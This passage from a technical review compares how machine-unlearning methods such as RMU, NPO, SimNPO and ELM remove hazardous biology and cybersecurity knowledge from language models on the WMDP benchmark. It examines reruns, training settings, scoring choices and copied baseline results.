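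RR ranks first, but its 0.01 lead over ELM is equivalent to less than half a percentage point of WMDP accuracy, which is too small to be meaningful. RR leads RMU by 0.12, but about 0.09 of that comes from MT-Bench, where RMU lost one point out of ten. Li and colleagues' RMU models lost at most a quarter of a point. Li and colleagues used a scale of 6.5 and a retain weight of 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, while Che and colleagues used 20 and 90 for Llama. Different settings might therefore have removed most of RR's lead over RMU.

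The methods also differed in which weights they could change. Following the original implementations, Che and colleagues trained low-rank adapters for RR, ELM and GradDiff and changed the model's own weights for the other methods. Gandikota and colleagues had found that using adapters accounted for 11 points of ELM's MMLU score, so adapters may partly explain the top two methods' rankings. However, GradDiff's poor result shows that adapters can't make up for a bad loss function.

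This group was also not entirely neutral, because it included ELM's and RepNoise's lead authors and two of the researchers behind LAT. The group therefore probably ran ELM close to its best settings. Still, RR finished first without such help, and LAT finished behind plain RMU.

Che and colleagues compared the forget score with results on a separate test of hazardous biology from the UK AI Security Institute. They included all 64 checkpoints and a TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released. The correlation with WMDP-Bio accuracy was 0.64, so WMDP-Bio accuracy accounts for about 40% of the variation in scores on the other test. This is some evidence that a falling forget score reflects more than a loss of the ability to answer WMDP's particular questions. But badly damaged models would do poorly on both tests, and this alone would produce some correlation.

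### Twelve methods, with written answers

Fan and colleagues included six of the same methods, leaving out RepNoise and PB&J. They added NPO, SimNPO and DPO, as well as three methods that build on these ideas:

- NPO+SAM looks for weights at which forgetting survives small changes to the model.
- NPO+IRM adds a penalty meant to keep the knowledge out when someone later fine-tunes the model on an unrelated task. It uses GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, as the example task.
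- IDK+AP trains refusals to hazardous questions while teaching the model to prefer normal answers over refusals elsewhere.

Each method trained for 125 steps with a batch size of 4, so it saw at most 500 forget examples. For the refusal-based methods, GPT-4o first turned the forget text into questions and answers. The tuning covered these ranges:

| Setting | Methods | Range searched |
|---|---|---|
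| Learning rate | All | 0.00001 to 0.00005 |
| Retain weight λ | Methods with a weighted retain loss | 1 to 5 |
| β | NPO, SimNPO, DPO, IDK+AP | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Size of the weight perturbation | NPO+SAM | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Weight of the added penalty | NPO+IRM | 0.1 to 2 |

Most other settings came from Che and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent. Where they agree, their results are somewhat weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

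SimNPO concentrates on text the model can predict, but only when β is large. With β = 2.5, a passage whose tokens have an average probability of 0.8 gets about 20 times the weight of one at 0.2. At β = 0.1, the top of the study's range, the two weights are 0.99 and 0.92, so the study tested a version of SimNPO that treats nearly all text alike and behaves much like gradient ascent with a correction for length.

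Fan and colleagues measured forgetting in two ways. The first was ordinary letter scoring on WMDP-Bio. The second was open-ended scoring, in which the model saw two examples of a short answer and then wrote its own. A separate language model judged whether each reply implied the reference answer, contradicted it or did neither, and the score was the share that implied it. They repeated the open-ended scoring with a larger judge of the same kind and with GPT-4o-mini.

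| Method | Share of written answers stating the correct fact (95% interval) | Larger judge | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| GradDiff | 0.03 (0.02–0.04) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.02 (0.01–0.03) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SimNPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO+SAM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO+IRM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 0.16 (0.14–0.18) | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| RR | 0.18 (0.16–0.20) | 0.20 | 0.15 |
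| RMU with LAT | 0.21 (0.19–0.23) | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ELM | 0.38 (0.35–0.40) | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 0.24 (0.22–0.27) | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| IDK+AP | 0.07 (0.06–0.09) | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The judges agree well enough that the broad pattern doesn't depend on which one is used. Low scores are harder to interpret, because a model that writes nonsense gets 0.00, which Fan and colleagues treat as the best possible score.

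In the printed example, the prompt contains the four options, and the base model's written reply begins with the letter of the right one. If every prompt was like this, a fluent model with no relevant knowledge could copy an option at random and be right about a quarter of the time. Figures of 0.00 to 0.03 would then be far too low for a working model that merely lacked the knowledge. IDK+AP's 0.07 may not indicate damage, since a refusal never states the fact. That explanation doesn't apply to NPO, which repeated a meaningless username over and over in the printed example. RMU wrote an ungrammatical sentence unrelated to the question. Letter scoring recorded the same wrong option, D, for both NPO and RMU.

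ELM's 0.38 is the one figure clearly above a quarter. It suggests that this ELM model still knew a fair amount.

### What the letters hide about NPO and RMU

Fan and colleagues investigated why NPO and RMU look alike under letter scoring by comparing the logits each model gave to A, B, C and D with those of its most likely tokens. NPO had lowered the logits of all four letters to similar values, far below those of the model's most likely tokens, which belonged to the malformed output. Letter scoring therefore recorded D as the answer because it had the highest logit of the four, even though the model was very unlikely to write any of them.

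RMU changed the logits more selectively. They stayed closer to the base model's overall but ranked the answer letters in a different order. RMU's loss should produce nearly the same logits for every hazardous question. The observed logits differ somewhat from that pattern, so some information about the question probably still reaches the output.

At full precision, NPO and RMU had almost equal forget scores (0.28 and 0.27), but NPO scored 0.46 on MMLU and RMU scored 0.60. If the base model scored 0.64 on MMLU, as in Che and colleagues' tests, NPO kept about 54% of the base model's above-chance score and RMU about 90%. Fan and colleagues describe the two families' multiple-choice utility as comparable, which is hard to reconcile with a 14-point gap on MMLU. Their measure also includes MathQA and TruthfulQA, where the gap may have been smaller.

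The forget scores also stayed low after compression. With the weights stored in 4 bits, NPO scored 0.28 and RMU 0.26, though RMU's MMLU score slipped to 0.56. But on the Harry Potter part of MUSE, the same compression raised NPO's score for remembered knowledge from 2.1 to 30.3.

A repeat on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from Alibaba, shows the problem with generation more clearly:

| Test | NPO | RMU |
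|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, letter scoring | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| WMDP-Bio, written answers | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| MMLU | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MathQA, multiple-choice maths | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K, written maths | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| IFEval, following written instructions | 0.14 | 0.45 |

The model unlearned with NPO lost only four more points on MMLU than the one unlearned with RMU, but it solved no GSM8K problems. It still gave some correct short answers about biology, so it doesn't always write nonsense. GSM8K requires several correct sentences in a row, so a model that sometimes writes nonsense is more likely to fail there than on a short answer.

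Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, also found RMU more selective. None of their models had unlearned chemistry, so WMDP-Chem could test knowledge the models should keep. RMU's results there stayed close to the base model's in the two question formats that offered answer options, while two NPO models did worse. RMU did less damage even though it had unlearned both biology and cybersecurity, while each NPO model had unlearned only one of them.

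### The final ranks

Fan and colleagues ranked the methods on four measures and averaged the ranks: forgetting measured by letter scoring, forgetting in written answers, multiple-choice utility (MMLU, MathQA and TruthfulQA), and utility in written answers (GSM8K and IFEval). RMU ranked first overall. SimNPO was the best of the five methods that push the model's outputs away from the base model's, DPO was the best of the refusal-based methods, and IDK+AP ranked last of the twelve.

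RMU's win is fairly convincing because this ranking favours its rivals. A model that writes gibberish ranks badly on written utility but takes a top place for written forgetting, which offsets the bad rank. The researchers also had no stake in RMU, whereas members of the group had developed SimNPO, NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM. SimNPO's first place within its own family is less informative because of the same ranking method and the group's role in developing it.

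They also varied the setting that balances forgetting against utility in RMU, SimNPO and DPO. At reasonable levels of utility, RMU forgot more than the other two. SimNPO's combined forget measure fell to zero sooner, but with a larger loss of utility. That measure is the harmonic mean of the letter and written scores, which is zero if either score is zero, so a model that writes only nonsense appears to have forgotten everything, whatever its letter score.

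The refusal-based methods had the worst forget scores under letter scoring, as expected from their losses. But DPO reduced the share of correct written answers from 0.70 to 0.24 and kept GSM8K and IFEval scores close to the base model's, so letter scoring alone would undervalue it.

IDK+AP damaged the model much more, although it also teaches refusals. Fan and colleagues suspected that it trains the model on the refusal text too abruptly, whereas DPO only has to make refusals more likely relative to real answers. They tested this by training with DPO for a few epochs before switching to IDK+AP. The model then kept more utility and still forgot the targeted knowledge. Their explanation is plausible, but any gentler start might have helped in the same way.

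### Where the two studies agree and clash

Both studies found that GradDiff and TAR ruin the model's writing. In one, both methods score near the minimum on MT-Bench. In the other, almost none of their written answers state the correct fact, and TAR does much worse than RMU on written utility. The two methods use quite different losses and failed under two sets of tests, so the finding is probably not due to one bad run. The copied settings weaken the evidence for TAR, since both groups may have run nearly the same version.

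LAT added little to RMU. It raised the forget score from 0.26 to 0.32 in Che and colleagues' test and the share of correct written answers from 0.16 to 0.21 in the other study. Neither study found that LAT consistently made the knowledge harder to recover.

The studies disagree about ELM and RR. ELM has a composite score of 0.95 in Che and colleagues' study but the most remaining knowledge in Fan and colleagues' study. One reason is that Che and colleagues never asked their models to write answers to WMDP questions, so their score couldn't detect knowledge that appears only in written answers. But Fan and colleagues also found weak forgetting under letter scoring for the group of methods that included ELM, so their ELM model may have unlearned less.

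The learning rates could explain this. Fan and colleagues searched rates up to 0.00005. Che and colleagues trained RMU at that rate, but they trained RR at 0.0001 and ELM at 0.0002. Low-rank adapters, which RR and ELM use, usually need higher learning rates than direct training, so the range suited RMU and probably left RR and ELM undertrained. ELM was also trained on at most 500 forget examples, compared with the 6,000 passages Gandikota and colleagues used.

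RR's share of correct written answers, 0.18, is statistically indistinguishable from RMU's 0.16. The studies used different tests of writing, and Che and colleagues' RMU model did unusually badly on MT-Bench. RR, ELM and RMU probably perform similarly on this base model when each is well tuned.

In their own tests of this base model, Gandikota and colleagues found that ELM led RMU by 14 points on Bio. When Che and colleagues, a group that includes ELM's lead author, tuned both methods, the difference was only two points.

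### Cybersecurity on Gemma

*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) has the tightest control over which weights change. Wang, Li and colleagues reran every baseline themselves on Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google chat model. All the fine-tuning methods changed the same weights, one matrix in the MLP of each of layers 1 to 3, and used the same data, batches and random seed.

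SSPU, the paper's own method, starts from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic. SSPU finds the features that respond most and least to the cybersecurity forget text. It then pushes forget activations toward a random direction built from the least relevant features, and penalizes weight changes outside the directions of the most relevant ones. An older alternative, SAE steering, subtracts a cybersecurity feature from the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights.

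| Gemma-2-2b-it | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.6% | 56.8% | 49.2% | 43.8% |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss and KL penalty | 29.1% | 50.9% | 46.4% | 0.8% |
| NPO | 28.2% | 52.4% | 41.6% | 0.8% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 47.1% | 39.8% |
| SAE steering, weaker | 29.9% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SAE steering, stronger | 27.1% | 25.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
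| SSPU | 23.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 42.1% |

Fan, Liu and colleagues had attributed RMU's advantage over NPO to RMU changing only three layers. This experiment tests that explanation because NPO also changed only three layers. NPO's MMLU accuracy fell by a moderate 4.5 points, so restricting which weights change may well help with multiple-choice questions. But its GSM8K accuracy fell from 43.8% to below 1%, despite a retain loss and a KL penalty meant to prevent such damage, while RMU kept 39.8%. The damage to text generation must therefore come largely from NPO's loss function or its settings.

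SSPU's advantage over RMU is less certain. The base model scored only 12.6 points above chance, and RMU removed 83% of that margin. SSPU scored slightly below chance (25%), so part of its 3.2-point lead cannot come from removing knowledge. On utility, SSPU did a little better on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and RMU did a little better on MMLU, all from a single random seed. The clearest result is that both methods preserve written maths far better than NPO and gradient ascent do.

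### Cybersecurity on Zephyr

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) tested cybersecurity unlearning on Zephyr-7B. It proposed adding a loss term to existing methods. The term pulls together the activations of two versions of the same forget passage and pushes both away from those of retain passages. This is meant to let the base method remove the forget material with less damage to neighbouring material.

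The comparison reran GradDiff, UNDIAL, NPO, SimNPO and PDU, which treats preserving the retain set as a constraint. It did not rerun RMU, and took the scores for RMU and the base model from the published RMU release.

| Zephyr-7B | Origin of scores | Cyber | MMLU | Cyber with extra term | MMLU with extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Published | 44.0% | 58.1% | – | – |
| GradDiff | Rerun | 26.2% | 48.6% | 26.8% | 53.0% |
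| UNDIAL | Rerun | 36.5% | 53.8% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| NPO | Rerun | 33.1% | 53.1% | 31.8% | 53.7% |
| SimNPO | Rerun | 28.9% | 52.6% | 26.0% | 52.2% |
| PDU | Rerun | 36.6% | 57.2% | 35.5% | 55.6% |
| RMU | Published | 28.2% | 57.1% | – | – |

Among the methods without the extra term, RMU has the best balance between forgetting and retained MMLU accuracy. GradDiff lowers the WMDP score by two points more than RMU, but it also lowers MMLU by 8.5 points more. UNDIAL and PDU change the model more gently and leave it with more than half of its above-chance score on Cyber.

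To combine the two columns, Tang and Khanna convert the Cyber score into the share of the above-chance score removed, then take the harmonic mean of that share and MMLU accuracy:

score = 2 × share removed × MMLU / (share removed + MMLU)

RMU removed 83% of the hazardous knowledge and kept an MMLU score of 0.571, for a combined score of 0.677. SimNPO with the extra term had a combined score of 0.674. The extra term improved the combined score of all five methods.

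The formula inflates the scores of damaged models because it doesn't subtract chance from MMLU accuracy. A model that guessed at random on every question would score 100% on removal and 25% on MMLU, for a combined score of 0.40. UNDIAL, which still works, gets only 0.456. GradDiff scores slightly higher than SimNPO (0.640 versus 0.633), but the WMDP experiment didn't test writing, so these figures don't show whether either model still produces usable text.

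The extra term may make a model's answers less coherent. Tang and Khanna used a gibberish classifier to check a SimNPO-trained model's answers about the authors it was trained to forget in TOFU. At the default strength, the extra term lowered the average probability that the classifier assigned to the answers being clean text from 0.87 to 0.59. A weaker setting avoided this and still improved forgetting on TOFU. They didn't report the same check for WMDP. NPO's improvement on WMDP may not come from the extra term, because the best run with it also used half the usual weight on the retain loss, which could lower the Cyber score by itself.

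### When the baselines collapse

A comparison on a shared base model can still fail if the baselines run at unsuitable settings. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) introduces NSRU, a method that trains the model toward chosen safe replies while restricting weight changes to protect retained knowledge. On Bio, NSRU lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 27.3% and MMLU from 57.7% to 56.5%. On Cyber, accuracy fell from 44.7% to 27.7% and MMLU to 57.5%.

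Gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and RMU all reduced scores to chance on both parts, but they also reduced MMLU scores to chance, between 23% and 27%. The experiment ran the first three methods with the default settings of OpenUnlearning, a shared code library, and RMU with its original procedure.

Some of the failed models have identical scores. On Bio, gradient ascent and GradDiff both got 24.04%, with 26.89% on MMLU. On Cyber, gradient ascent and RMU both got 26.57%, with 22.95% on MMLU. Separately trained models are unlikely to match so exactly unless they always chose the same letter, whatever the question. RMU usually lowers MMLU by only a few points when someone tunes it for the model, so its collapse here reflects a failed run. NSRU's scores look good, but its lead of more than 30 points on MMLU is almost no evidence of how it would compare with a working RMU model.

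## Reruns by other groups and which gains survive them

A rerun is a test of a published method by people other than its authors. Most reruns on WMDP come from groups that needed baselines for their own methods. These groups chose different training text, settings and stopping points, so their results show how much each method depends on those choices.

The table covers biology, which has the most reruns. Because base models start from different scores, the last two columns show the percentage of the base model's above-chance Bio score that was lost and the percentage of its above-chance MMLU score that remained. An ideal method would have 100% in both.

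| Method | Who ran it | Base model | Bio after | MMLU after | Bio margin removed | MMLU margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Li and colleagues (its inventors) | Zephyr-7B | 31.2 | 57.1 | 84% | 97% |
| RMU | Gandikota and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 30.5 | 57.5 | 86% | 97% |
| RMU | Zhang, Zhong and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 30.4 | 56.1 | 86% | 93% |
| RMU | Zhong and colleagues, with a retain set | Zephyr-7B | 31.9 | 57.2 | 82% | 97% |
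| RMU | Zhong and colleagues, no retain set | Zephyr-7B | 25.8 | 25.5 | 98% | 2% |
| RMU | Wang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 40.9 | 42.4 | 60% | 49% |
| RMU | Wang and colleagues | Phi-1.5B | 45.7 | 41.0 | 27% | 85% |
| RMU | Che and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26 | 59 | 98% | 87% |
| NPO | Zhong and colleagues, with a retain set | Zephyr-7B | 63.2 | 57.6 | 1% | 98% |
| NPO | Zhong and colleagues, no retain set | Zephyr-7B | 62.7 | 56.9 | 3% | 96% |
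| NPO | Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, with a KL penalty | Zephyr-7B | 32.7 | 55.0 | 80% | 89% |
| NPO | Wang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 48.2 | 44.0 | 41% | 53% |
| NPO | Wang and colleagues | Phi-1.5B | 50.6 | 40.9 | 10% | 84% |
| NPO | Koh and colleagues | StableLM Zephyr 3B | 37.3 | 35.3 | 56% | 51% |
| SimNPO | Zhong and colleagues, no retain set | Zephyr-7B | 27.1 | 47.4 | 95% | 68% |
| ELM | Gandikota and colleagues (its inventors) | Zephyr-7B | 29.7 | 56.6 | 88% | 94% |
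| ELM | Che and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24 | 59 | 100% | 87% |

Three outside groups reproduced RMU's original result on Zephyr-7B, with Bio scores within a point of the inventors' 31.2% and MMLU scores within about a point of the original. The Bio differences are smaller than the sampling error of about 1.3 points, and no other method has this much independent support. But Li and colleagues published settings for Zephyr-7B, so the outside groups may have shown only that those settings work on that model. On Phi-1.5B, a small Microsoft model outside the original experiments, RMU removed only 27% of the margin.

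NPO's results are far less consistent. On the same base model, one group found that NPO removed almost nothing, while another found that it removed 80% of the Bio margin with a modest loss in general performance. Both runs used a retain loss, which penalizes drift from the base model on other text, so its presence can't explain the difference.

Some published gains are smaller than this spread. *OFMU* (2025) reports RMU forget scores of 28.7% on Bio and 31.7% on Cyber, with margins of error of about half a point. Its own method scores 1.5 and 2.1 points lower, a difference it reports as statistically significant. But RMU's Bio score on Zephyr-7B varies by over 10 points between groups that used a retain set, and a margin of error from one group's runs doesn't include that variation.

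### The retain text

Without a retain set, RMU left Zephyr-7B at chance on both WMDP-Bio and MMLU. This is expected, because RMU pushes the model's activations on virology text toward a fixed vector, and nothing in the remaining loss penalizes the model for doing the same with all text. The biology and cybersecurity runs ended with the same MMLU score, 25.50%, probably because both models always chose the same letter.

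Some researchers leave out the retain set on purpose, because a developer may not have suitable text. *CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) and *WIN-U* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) propose methods for this situation. Running the baselines under the same restriction makes sense there, but RMU was designed with a retain loss. In the DUET paper's main table, plain "RMU" means the run without retain text, and the working version has an extra symbol after its name, so anyone who copies the row labelled "RMU" will report the version that destroys the model.

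*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (the NSRU paper) reports a very similar collapsed RMU run, which scored 24.7% on Bio and 23.0% on MMLU. A missing or very weak retain loss would produce these scores, and so would an excessive learning rate.

Retain text that is too close to the forget text may cause the opposite failure. When Dang and colleagues trained Adaptive RMU with WMDP's own retain set of harmless biology and computing text, it removed almost nothing at any layer. This agrees with Li and colleagues' reason for choosing Wikitext. Dang and colleagues found that the biology forget and retain sets overlapped by 20.8% for single words and 5.5% for pairs of words. Any two collections of biology papers will share many words, so this doesn't prove that the overlap caused the failure. But the explanation fits how RMU works,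 since training would push the shared terms toward a random vector in the forget set and hold them in place in the retain set.

RMU can therefore ruin a model, unlearn selectively or do nothing, depending on the retain text. The choice of retain text might help explain Wang and colleagues' weak RMU result. They describe their WMDP retain data as harmless academic text plus Wikitext in one place and as Wikitext alone in another. If the RMU run used the mixture, it should have removed less hazardous knowledge than with Wikitext alone, but that wouldn't explain why the MMLU score also fell by 18 points.

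### The forget text

Lee and colleagues, who developed UNDO, got RMU to work using WMDP's original papers, but for other methods they had to rewrite the text as questions and answers. They suspected that those methods were distinguishing forget text from retain text by its style.

RMU may avoid this problem because it acts on an early layer, where an activation depends heavily on the current word and the words next to it. A question about a virus contains many of the same words as a paper about it. A model trained with a loss on its outputs can instead rely on any feature that distinguishes the two sets, including the layout of a journal article. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

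Rewriting the training text doesn't reliably make the other methods work. Zhong and colleagues trained every baseline on both the original text and a question-and-answer version, then reported the better result. NPO still scored about 63% on Bio. Their rewritten set had only 200 questions per field, so a larger set might still help.

*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) compares forget sets more systematically, using RMU and ELM. A language model wrote textbook-style passages on each hazardous field, and the paper compares these with WMDP's own forget sets, a simpler synthetic set and text selected by keyword. The textbook-style passages generally performed closest to WMDP's forget sets and sometimes outperformed them.

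Text selected by keyword worked about as well as the alternatives for cybersecurity when RMU was applied to Mistral-7B-Instruct, but it did noticeably worse for biology with ELM. The cybersecurity result is unsurprising, because WMDP's own cybersecurity set also began with a keyword search. WMDP's biology set contains papers that the question writers used, and a keyword search can't easily reproduce that link to the questions.

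*EvoMU* (2026) and *GROM* (2026) both train on the WMDP-Bio multiple-choice questions as the forget set, then measure forgetting by accuracy on WMDP-Bio. A model could get a low score by learning to avoid the right letter on those questions. Li and colleagues kept the questions out of training to test whether forgetting generalizes, so scores from these two papers don't belong in a ranking with the others.

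### Steps, learning rates and layers

Even groups that use the same text differ widely in how much they train. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) gives settings for NPO and RMU on Zephyr-7B, and *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) gives them for an RMU baseline. The table also includes the settings that Fan, Wang and colleagues used for NPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Source | Method | Amount of training | Learning rates searched | Retain weights searched |
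|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* | NPO | 2,000 steps | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 1 to 2.5 |
| Fan, Wang and colleagues | NPO | 125 steps | 0.00001 to 0.00005 | 1 to 5 |
| *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* | RMU | 800 passages in batches of 4 | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 1 to 10 |
| *Reasoning Model Unlearning* | RMU | 2,000 passages in batches of 4 | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 1 to 10 |

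Adam, the usual kind of optimizer for language models, moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step, so the learning rate times the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move. For NPO, this limit varies 16-fold, from 0.00125 (125 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001) to 0.02 (2,000 steps at the same rate). For RMU, the number of batches ranges from 200 (800 passages) to 500 (2,000 passages) and the learning rate varies 100-fold, so the limit varies 250-fold.

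When Li and colleagues trained Yi-34B with RMU's predecessor, the activations on hazardous text grew sharply only after about 200 steps. A group that stopped there on a similar model might miss most of the effect and conclude that the method barely works. The retain weights also differ greatly from the 1,200 that Li and colleagues used for RMU on Zephyr-7B, but the numbers may not be directly comparable because two programs can scale their losses differently.

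The choice of layers is another possible cause of NPO's failure. Yang and colleagues let every method change only the layers that RMU changes. This holds all methods to the same restriction, but it may handicap those designed to change the whole model. The restriction can't fully explain NPO's failure, because SimNPO reached 27.1% on Bio under the same conditions.

NPO's handling of long passages is a likelier cause. Yang and colleagues cut each passage at 512 tokens, and NPO gives a passage less weight in training as the probability of the whole passage falls. With β at 0.1, making every token 11% less likely cuts the weight of a passage of that length to about 0.005. The passage then has almost no effect on training, even though the model still predicts each token nearly as well as before. SimNPO averages over tokens, so the same change barely affects its weight. Adam partly offsets NPO's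 lower weight by rescaling small gradients, so the weighting is probably only part of the explanation.

Yang and colleagues also blame losses computed over whole passages, and one of their ablations supports this. CALIBURN lowers the probability of each token separately, pushing harder on tokens the model still predicts confidently. On questions about the Harry Potter books, it reduced a knowledge score from 40.0 to 0.7, while a version that averaged over the tokens in each answer reduced it only to 35.0.

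Some methods have a very narrow range of useful settings. In the DUET comparison, plain gradient ascent reduced both Bio and MMLU to about 25%, while adding a KL penalty on retain text left Bio at 62.8%, almost the base score. There may be a useful compromise between these two results, but neither run reached it. Wang and colleagues had similar trouble with GradDiff, which reduced Zephyr-7B to 24.7% on Bio and 27.1% on MMLU but lowered Phi-1.5B's Bio score only from 53.3% to 46.0%. Phi's Cyber score rose from 33.4% to 40.0%.

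### Which version of the model gets reported

Researchers usually produce many versions of an unlearned model and publish one. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* describes choosing the NPO model whose performance stayed closest to the original Zephyr-7B. This protects utility but favours models that have changed little. Koh and colleagues chose a model for each method that scored near 35% on MMLU, which favours strong forgetting.

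Their rule also removes most of NPO's usual advantage over gradient ascent. On StableLM Zephyr 3B, which began at 53.0% on Bio and 35.8% on Cyber, the results were:

| Method | Bio | Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 39.8% | 29.8% | 35.1% |
| NPO | 37.3% | 30.1% | 35.3% |
| Koh and colleagues' own method | 36.5% | 29.8% | 35.2% |

NPO's 2.5-point lead over gradient ascent on Bio could easily be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the two methods score about the same on Cyber. Gradient ascent looks very poor in many other comparisons because it runs until the model collapses. NPO slows that collapse, which makes it easier to stop at a good point, but this advantage matters little when the versions being compared are chosen to have equal MMLU scores.

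### Copied results

The DUET and CALIBURN papers both report that NPO leaves Zephyr-7B's Bio score near 63%. Both figures almost certainly come from the same run, not from independent ones. All three DUET authors also worked on CALIBURN, which appeared a month later. The two WMDP tables share eight baselines with four scores each, and 31 of the 32 scores match to the second decimal. The remaining score is 57.57 in one paper and 57.67 in the other, which looks like a typing error.

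The scores in DUET's table may not all come from the same test either. Zhong and colleagues say they measured WMDP accuracy on 500 sampled questions, so each question should be worth 0.2 points. RMU's score of 31.89% can't come from one such sample, but it matches 406 correct answers out of the full 1,273 questions. Nearly all the other baseline scores also fit the full benchmark. DUET's own scores of 29.40% on Bio and 26.60% on Cyber match 147 and 133 correct answers out of 500, and no whole number of correct answers on the full sets would produce them.

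DUET's results therefore probably come from a sample and the baselines' from all the questions. On 500 questions, DUET's Bio score has a standard error of about two points, so its 2.5-point lead is weak evidence that it beats RMU. Its MMLU score is also suspicious, because it is higher than the base model's (60.6% against 58.1%) and unlearning shouldn't add general knowledge. The paper describes an MMLU test with five solved examples in the prompt, which tends to raise scores, but other groups got 58.1% from the base model without examples, so DUET's advantage in utility may come partly from the prompt.

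The same lab's Harry Potter results show that copying can also preserve an outdated baseline. Between the two papers, which used the same base model, SimNPO's knowledge score on the official questions fell from 17.6 to 6.5 and its MMLU score fell from 60.4% to 51.8%. The lab had evidently found a stronger setting or run SimNPO differently, but the SimNPO scores it reported on WMDP didn't change.

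Other groups copy published results because running every baseline takes a lot of compute. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, ran 16 baselines on TOFU under one protocol, but on WMDP they compared their method with "the published state of the art". Tang and Khanna also copied the published score for RMU, so their table adds no evidence that the score is right.

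### Which results hold up

When RMU is tuned, its selective forgetting holds up in several independent reruns, including the two large comparisons on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model can also still write readable text. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), RMU scored 7.15 for readability on text the model should still handle, compared with 1.71 for NPO and 0.00 for GradDiff. The measure is rough, since the base model scored only 5.53, but RMU's lead over the other two methods is large.

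RMU depends on retain text that differs clearly from the forget text, and its lead over other methods may not extend beyond WMDP. When Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model while preserving addition and subtraction, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to forget. MaxEnt did better on both, with 80% and 1.3%. Representation rerouting (RR) also did well in the two large comparisons, though it has been rerun less often and the groups that ran those comparisons shared many settings.

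GradDiff can reach a low forget score, but no rerun has found a setting that does so with little loss of utility. Tang and Khanna came closest, with 26.2% on Cyber and a 9.5-point loss on MMLU. NPO has one good result on Zephyr-7B, from the group that proposed HGU, but nobody has reproduced its favourable trade-off. In other runs on WMDP, NPO either produced little forgetting or achieved it only with serious damage to utility.

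SimNPO's improvement over NPO has better support. In Tang and Khanna's rerun, SimNPO lowered the Cyber score by four points more than NPO did, with almost the same MMLU score. SimNPO also unlearned more than NPO in the DUET comparison, but it lost more MMLU accuracy there, so stronger training could explain part of the difference. SimNPO still lowers MMLU by about 4 to 11 points in these reruns, while a well-tuned RMU lowers it by about one point on the same model.

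Ordinary refusal training had little effect on the forget scores in the DUET comparison, as expected under letter scoring. Zephyr-7B's Bio score rose from 63.7% to 64.8%, and its Cyber score fell from 43.7% to 40.9%. DUET also trains the model to refuse, but it copies the teacher's raw scores for 1,000 possible next tokens. These may include the answer letters, which could be why its forget scores fell much further. No other group has rerun DUET in the comparisons so far, and the CALIBURN paper omits it from its WMDP table.

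ELM works when tuned on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the group that confirmed this included its lead author. The fully independent comparison found much weaker forgetting, probably because it trained ELM too little. ELM's sensitivity to keyword-selected biology text suggests it needs a good forget set. For UNDO, the WMDP evidence comes only from its developers. They had to rewrite the forget set to get usable results from the MaxEnt version, so that version belongs among the methods that work only on certain text. UNDIAL forgot little in Tang and Khanna's rerun. In Turani and colleagues' TOFU tests, it was often among the best baselines, but it almost failed to forget 1% of the authors with a 3-billion-parameter model.

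Among the methods trained to resist recovery of the removed knowledge, TAR kept its low forget score in reruns, but both large comparisons found that it severely damaged the model's writing. In the same comparisons, adding LAT to RMU gave no consistent benefit. RepNoise removed biology knowledge in two reruns, but in one of them much of the cybersecurity knowledge remained. RepNoise's lead author helped with the other rerun.

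Several of the best recent results have no outside rerun in any of these comparisons, including HGU's near-chance scores with almost no loss on MMLU and the results of UUE, SSPU, NSRU, OFMU and CALIBURN. Even in its own paper, CALIBURN doesn't beat ordinary RMU on both measures. It lowered Bio accuracy to 28.4%, compared with 31.9% for RMU with a retain set, but its MMLU score was also lower, at 51.4% compared with 57.2%. Its advantage is that it needs no retain text.

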